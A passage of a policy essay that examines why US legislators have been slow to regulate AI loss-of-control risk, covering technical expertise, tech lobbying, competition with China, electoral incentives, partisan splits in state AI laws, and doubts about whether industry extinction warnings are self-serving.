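If a shortage of knowledge were the explanation, the legislators who know most about AI should also have become concerned first. In May 2023, the only member of Congress with a graduate degree in AI was Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. In *Digital data guardrails are the first step in regulating AI* (2023), he contrasted the "evil robots with red laser eyes" of science fiction with risks that he called far more abstract but equally concerning. The Press Herald reported that he put data privacy and antitrust ahead of the hypothetical end of humanity. His technical training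 evidently didn't make him an early alarmist, though according to his *Technology* page he later wrote the FRONTIER Act, a bill on oversight of the most advanced AI, with the Democrat Lori Trahan.

One congressman's example is weak evidence, but the German academics also doubted loss of control more than the public did. Better advice might therefore improve officials' judgment without raising their concern. Researchers could study this by comparing the AI bills sponsored by offices that got a science fellow with those sponsored by offices that wanted one but didn't get one. Fellows and offices partly choose each other, so the two groups would differ in other ways, but the comparison would still be more informative than one expert's career.

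### Lobbying, China and delayed costs

Moran reports that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, or about 357 lobbyists for 535 members. These lobbyists presumably also work on taxes, antitrust and other issues, so the figure doesn't measure how much pressure Congress faces over AI safety.

Where lobbying matters, a bill's fate probably depends on who would bear its costs, even if legislators' view of the risk stays the same. Jacobson and colleagues, who surveyed state legislators about AI, also studied four debates over state AI laws. Insurance groups backed one of these laws and resisted another. In Idaho in 2019, a trade group for bail insurers helped draft a law that opened pretrial risk-assessment tools to public inspection. Courts can use such tools in place of cash bail, which threatened the insurers' business. The Republican-dominated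 legislature passed the law unanimously. In Colorado in 2021, ten insurance associations opposed or sought to weaken a bill on the use of AI in insurance, and it passed on a party-line vote. No established industry seems likely to gain from rules on loss of control as clearly as the bail insurers did from Idaho's law.

An official who is alarmed about AI may still oppose slowing its development because of competition with China. Suppose an official puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% if both countries race, 4% if only the United States slows down, and 1% if both do. The official also thinks that falling behind China would carry a separate 3% chance of an equally bad outcome. Slowing down alone would then raise the total danger from 5% to about 7%, while a joint slowdown would cut it to 1%. A briefing that doubled the three AI estimates would not change either choice, because slowing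 down alone would still be more dangerous (about 11%) than racing (10%). These numbers are invented, but a survey could test the reasoning by asking officials whether they would support the same limits on AI if China adopted them too. If low perceived risk were the only obstacle, China's participation should make little difference to their answers.

The US government can impose AI restrictions quickly for reasons other than loss of control. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on June 12, 2026, the government issued an export-control directive that suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Hugging Face break-in became public a month later. The directive concerned who could use the models, not whether people could shut them down.

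The benefits of AI may also arrive before its costs. In the institute's survey, the median expert saw a 62% chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. If such an event does happen, experts gave a one-in-four chance that it will come by 2031. Combining these medians gives a probability by 2031 of roughly

0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 0.16.

The median estimate of the probability that a catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 was only 0.08% with slow AI progress and 1% with rapid progress. House members face voters every two years, and voters rarely credit politicians for preventing a disaster. If these incentives explain inaction, legislators with more time before their next election should be readier to act. The six senators who spoke up in September 2026 fit this pattern, since none was on the ballot that year, but that could easily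 be chance.

### How the parties divide over remedies

In a survey of 129 state legislators, Jacobson and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans differed much more in their support for regulating AI than in their concern about it. If concern determined support for regulation, the two differences should be about the same size.

| Answer, December 2021 to early 2022 | Democrats | Republicans |
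|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Prefer formal government regulation | 67% | 38% |
| Risks of autonomous weapons outweigh benefits | 65% | 29% |
| Risks of police use outweigh benefits | 51% | 18% |
| Risks of autonomous vehicles outweigh benefits | 28% | 31% |

This favors an explanation based on party, but the margins of error are wide because the sample included only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. The 6-point difference in concern could be as large as 22 points, and the 29-point difference over regulation could be as small as 12. Answers to the questions about police and weapons also show that party can shape perceived risk itself, at least where the parties already disagree.

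In the legislative debates, support shifted with the stated problem and the proposed remedy. Supporters of the Idaho bill first presented it partly as protection against racial bias, and an opponent called it a "solution in search of a problem." The supporters then dropped a requirement that the tools be free of bias and argued for transparency alone, which both parties accepted. In 2019, Illinois passed a law, with support from both parties, requiring employers to tell applicants when AI would analyze their video interviews and to get their consent. Two years later, an amendment requiring some employers to report applicants' race lost the support of a small group of Republicans.

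Colorado's insurance bill, which concerned racial discrimination, divided legislators entirely along party lines. A year later, some Republicans who had opposed it voted for strict limits on facial recognition in schools and policing. Six academics had testified or written in favor of the limits, and industry opposition was weak. Jacobson and colleagues attribute such successes to "subsystem shopping", the strategy of attaching a new issue to whichever policy area has the easiest politics. They studied only bills that became law, so we can't tell from their cases how often party conflict stops a bill from passing.

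Loss of control is not yet clearly a Democratic or Republican issue. In February 2026, Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argued that the left had largely refused to engage seriously with AI. By September, most of the members of Congress calling for urgent action were Democrats. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the original FRONTIER Act, but the tougher SAFE AI Act had only one Republican backer by December. Agreement in the states also weakened as proposals moved from mild measures to more demanding ones.

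### Whether the warnings serve AI companies

Some officials may distrust warnings of extinction because AI companies issue them. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares these companies to cigarette makers, whose executives met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives use warnings of future catastrophes to draw attention away from present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes, and to claim that only they can control the technology. The main political example is Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, who repeated the extinction warning in September 2023 and praised voluntary rules designed by AI companies. According to Kayser-Bril, she pushed a few months later to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

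If Kayser-Bril is right, talk of extinction registered strongly with von der Leyen. But the order of events doesn't show that the warning led to weaker rules, and Kayser-Bril offers no direct evidence that the companies planned it.

People outside the companies issue similar warnings. More than 100 experts worked on *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a scientific review that covers loss of control. An advisory panel included representatives nominated by 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the EU, and the independent experts had full discretion over the content. Their concern is hard to dismiss as marketing, although many other independent experts doubt the danger. A warning could also be true even if a company profits from it.

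If the charge is right, companies will lobby for rules that cost them little. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* criticizes Anthropic's chief executive along these lines. Amodei expected powerful AI within a year or two but wanted legislation on loss of control to start with transparency. He said transparency would provide evidence for stronger rules later, while overly prescriptive laws could become "safety theater." Either caution or self-interest could explain that request. In September 2026, Amodei went further and urged companies to slow down, which would be a costly request if he only wanted to avoid regulation.

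An experiment could measure how much this suspicion matters to officials. Each official would receive the same warning, attributed at random to an AI company's chief executive, a university researcher or a former employee with no remaining stake in the company. If officials found the warning much less believable when it came from the executive, suspicion of motives would be part of why warnings fail, and explaining the danger more clearly would not remove that suspicion.
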